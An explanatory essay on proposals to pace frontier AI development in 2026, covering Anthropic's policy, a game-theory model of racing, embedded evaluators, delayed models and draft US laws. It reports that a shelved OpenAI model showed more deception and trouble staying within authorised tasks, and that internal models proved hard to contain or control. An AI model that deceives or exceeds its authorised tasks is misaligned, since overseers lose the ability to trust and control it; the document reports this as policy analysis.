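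Competition was only part of the reason. In the new policy, Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals move ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic might also have been unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. The pledge therefore became harder to keep as models grew more powerful and keeping it mattered more.

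One threshold in the new policy is AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the autumn Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At that point the policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, alignment checks that use interpretability, and an outside review of the company's risk report, but not for a pause.

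Anthropic returned to the idea of a pause in its June 2026 report on AI that builds itself, but only a pause that developers would take together. According to the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), several well-funded frontier developers would have to take part, with rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. Anthropic said a company that paused alone would mainly let another developer take the lead.

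### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

A simple game shows the problem. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or carry on. Each result has a score for each developer, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B would both rather slow down together (3 each) than race (2 each). But whatever B does, A scores higher by carrying on, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 2 instead of 1 if B carries on. The same is true for B, so they end up racing.

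Suppose the scores are monthly and the two companies agree to slow down for a year. If both keep the agreement, each earns 36 points. A company that secretly keeps racing earns 48 if its rival never finds out. If the rival finds out after one month and starts racing again, the company that cheated earns 4 points in the first month and 2 in each of the other 11, or 26 in total. Cheating earns more than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Verification can therefore give companies a reason to keep the agreement, even without a penalty for breaking it.

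A law could go further and make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did, provided a regulator reliably caught any company that carried on and fined it 2 points each month.

The scores are open to dispute. Max Tegmark, who calls the race suicidal, would say that a company that races alone also endangers itself. If this danger lowered its score from 4 to 2, it would gain nothing by racing while others slowed down, and each company would mainly need assurance that the others were slowing down. Statements of support from rivals would then matter more than in the original game.

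### The September plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, with a plan in three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer lets outside experts work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
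3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for rivals. Amodei compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

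This step matters most for the game, because an evaluator inside a company could notice a secret training run within weeks. In practice, evaluators have had less access than was promised. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are doing good things but not showing evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Such secrecy also limits what evaluators can publish, as it did in METR's report on Anthropic.

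Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". He had backed a call for a six-month halt in 2023, but Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, so his support isn't fully independent. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and open models to thrive.

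None of these replies included a date or a limit on capability. The one firm commitment, to evaluators, is a much smaller burden on a company than holding back a model.

Competition law makes the second step harder. A court might treat an agreement to improve products more slowly like an agreement to produce less, which can drive up prices. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid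 much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another.

### Models that developers held back

OpenAI has gone beyond making statements about safety. It paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before offering the model to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

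Shelving a nearly finished product because of its alignment is strong evidence that safety tests can stop a launch. But customers didn't wait long, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI rates the model "high" for its ability to contribute to AI self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It says no incident caused the delay and that it wants the time to protect the weights and improve alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

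Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller beside the recent acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. At that rate, the following 13 months brought nearly 25 months of progress at the old pace, a gain of about a year. Stopping all work for six weeks would undo about 11 weeks of that gain. Anthropic isn't stopping all work, since smaller-scale research will continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

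Other developers have not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had agreed in September that the pace should slow. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement.

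Holding back a release also leaves some of the danger in place. On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

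Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, supports Anthropic's point about internal models. Internal use could even combine the drawbacks of going ahead and holding back, because the company would keep using the model to build stronger AI while hospitals and laboratories outside it went without.

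### Five principles for a law

Amodei disclosed the training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also outlines a law for frontier developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his earlier request, in June, for mandatory testing. The new outline also covers training and internal use. The table compares Amodei's five principles, as Diario TI summarises them, with Anthropic's voluntary steps.

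| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before each frontier model's training or internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; regulators could block training, internal use or release | Works with METR and with British and American government testers |
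| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Has begun, with some limits on access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed one training run; put general releases on hold |

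The difference between 14 and 90 days is large. Suppose that every 120 days a company trains a model that advances the frontier. With a 14-day wait, it can use each new model for capability research for 106 of those days. With a 90-day wait, it can use the model for only 30 days and has to rely on the previous one for the rest. Both versions exempt safety work, so someone would have to decide what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions during long tasks, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

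Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he proposes no specific values and would let a qualified agency set them. Such thresholds again raise a problem that helped end the 2023 pledge, since Anthropic couldn't always tell when its own models had crossed one.

Later that day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested a way to measure capability. They would limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers have shown that their safeguards are good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

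To compare models, they would use perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity is precise, but two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hack or deceive. OpenAI's plan also relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, although OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common rules.

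Zvi supports much of Amodei's outline but doubts that it could be enforced. A company could comply with the law by writing a risk report that revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already has one document to comply with California's law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

### What Washington has done

President Donald Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*. But on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January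 31, 2027.

The deadlines are near enough that we can soon check whether they are met. But the companies could hire auditors before anyone had set standards for the audits, and the accord doesn't require the companies to slow down.

The US government has been willing to compel AI companies to act in individual cases. A June executive order created a voluntary system for testing models before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal shows that the government can stop a model quickly, but companies can't plan around unpublished rules.

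Several members of Congress have proposed formal rules, but none had become law by early December. Transformer compared the first three proposals in the table. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main measures | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations of frontier models | No binding federal safety standards |
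| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A model could already do harm inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed warning signs, and a pause in advanced development | Would not bind developers abroad |

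The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline, but it might take effect too late. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027.

Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in response to Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei objects to a ban partly because it would not stop authoritarian states from building the technology first. An American law that only slowed AI would not stop them either. Amodei would combine his proposed law with tighter controls on chips and on China's access to foreign data centres. He has also praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from an agreement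 on how fast to develop AI.

### Who gains from the warnings and the promises?

David Sacks, a technology investor, thinks the warnings serve Anthropic. In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, he accused the company of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, so strict rules might protect them from smaller competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar charge about Amodei's second essay. He added that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

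Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's AI safety law, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because many of them are Anthropic's customers. His 2026 outline also covers only frontier developers. A company trying to limit its own obligations would not want the outline's terms, which would let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

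Anthropic's lobbying fits that outline less well. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which came to light in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the company is lobbying for minimal oversight, regardless of what it writes in its essays.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving Anthropic and the industry, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He said the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. Critics who share this view think promises of cures make the race look generous and help fund it. Anthropic made such promises in its video for investors, then raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced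 the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price can't show why people bought, but investors clearly didn't punish the company for caution.

Altman can cite his decision to put off OpenAI's share sale as evidence that the company put safety first. He told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the questions about safety. The delay was probably a small sacrifice, since OpenAI's finance chief had recently told staff that a sale could come as early as 2027.

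Amodei responds to the charge of racing by arguing that a careful company at the front leads others to raise their safety standards. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then often become interested in the same practices. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that copying Anthropic's practices helps little if those practices are inadequate.

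Zvi also notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if safe AI turned out to be impossible, and then to stop as he has promised. In its 2023 pledge, Anthropic had at least tried to specify in advance what would make it stop.
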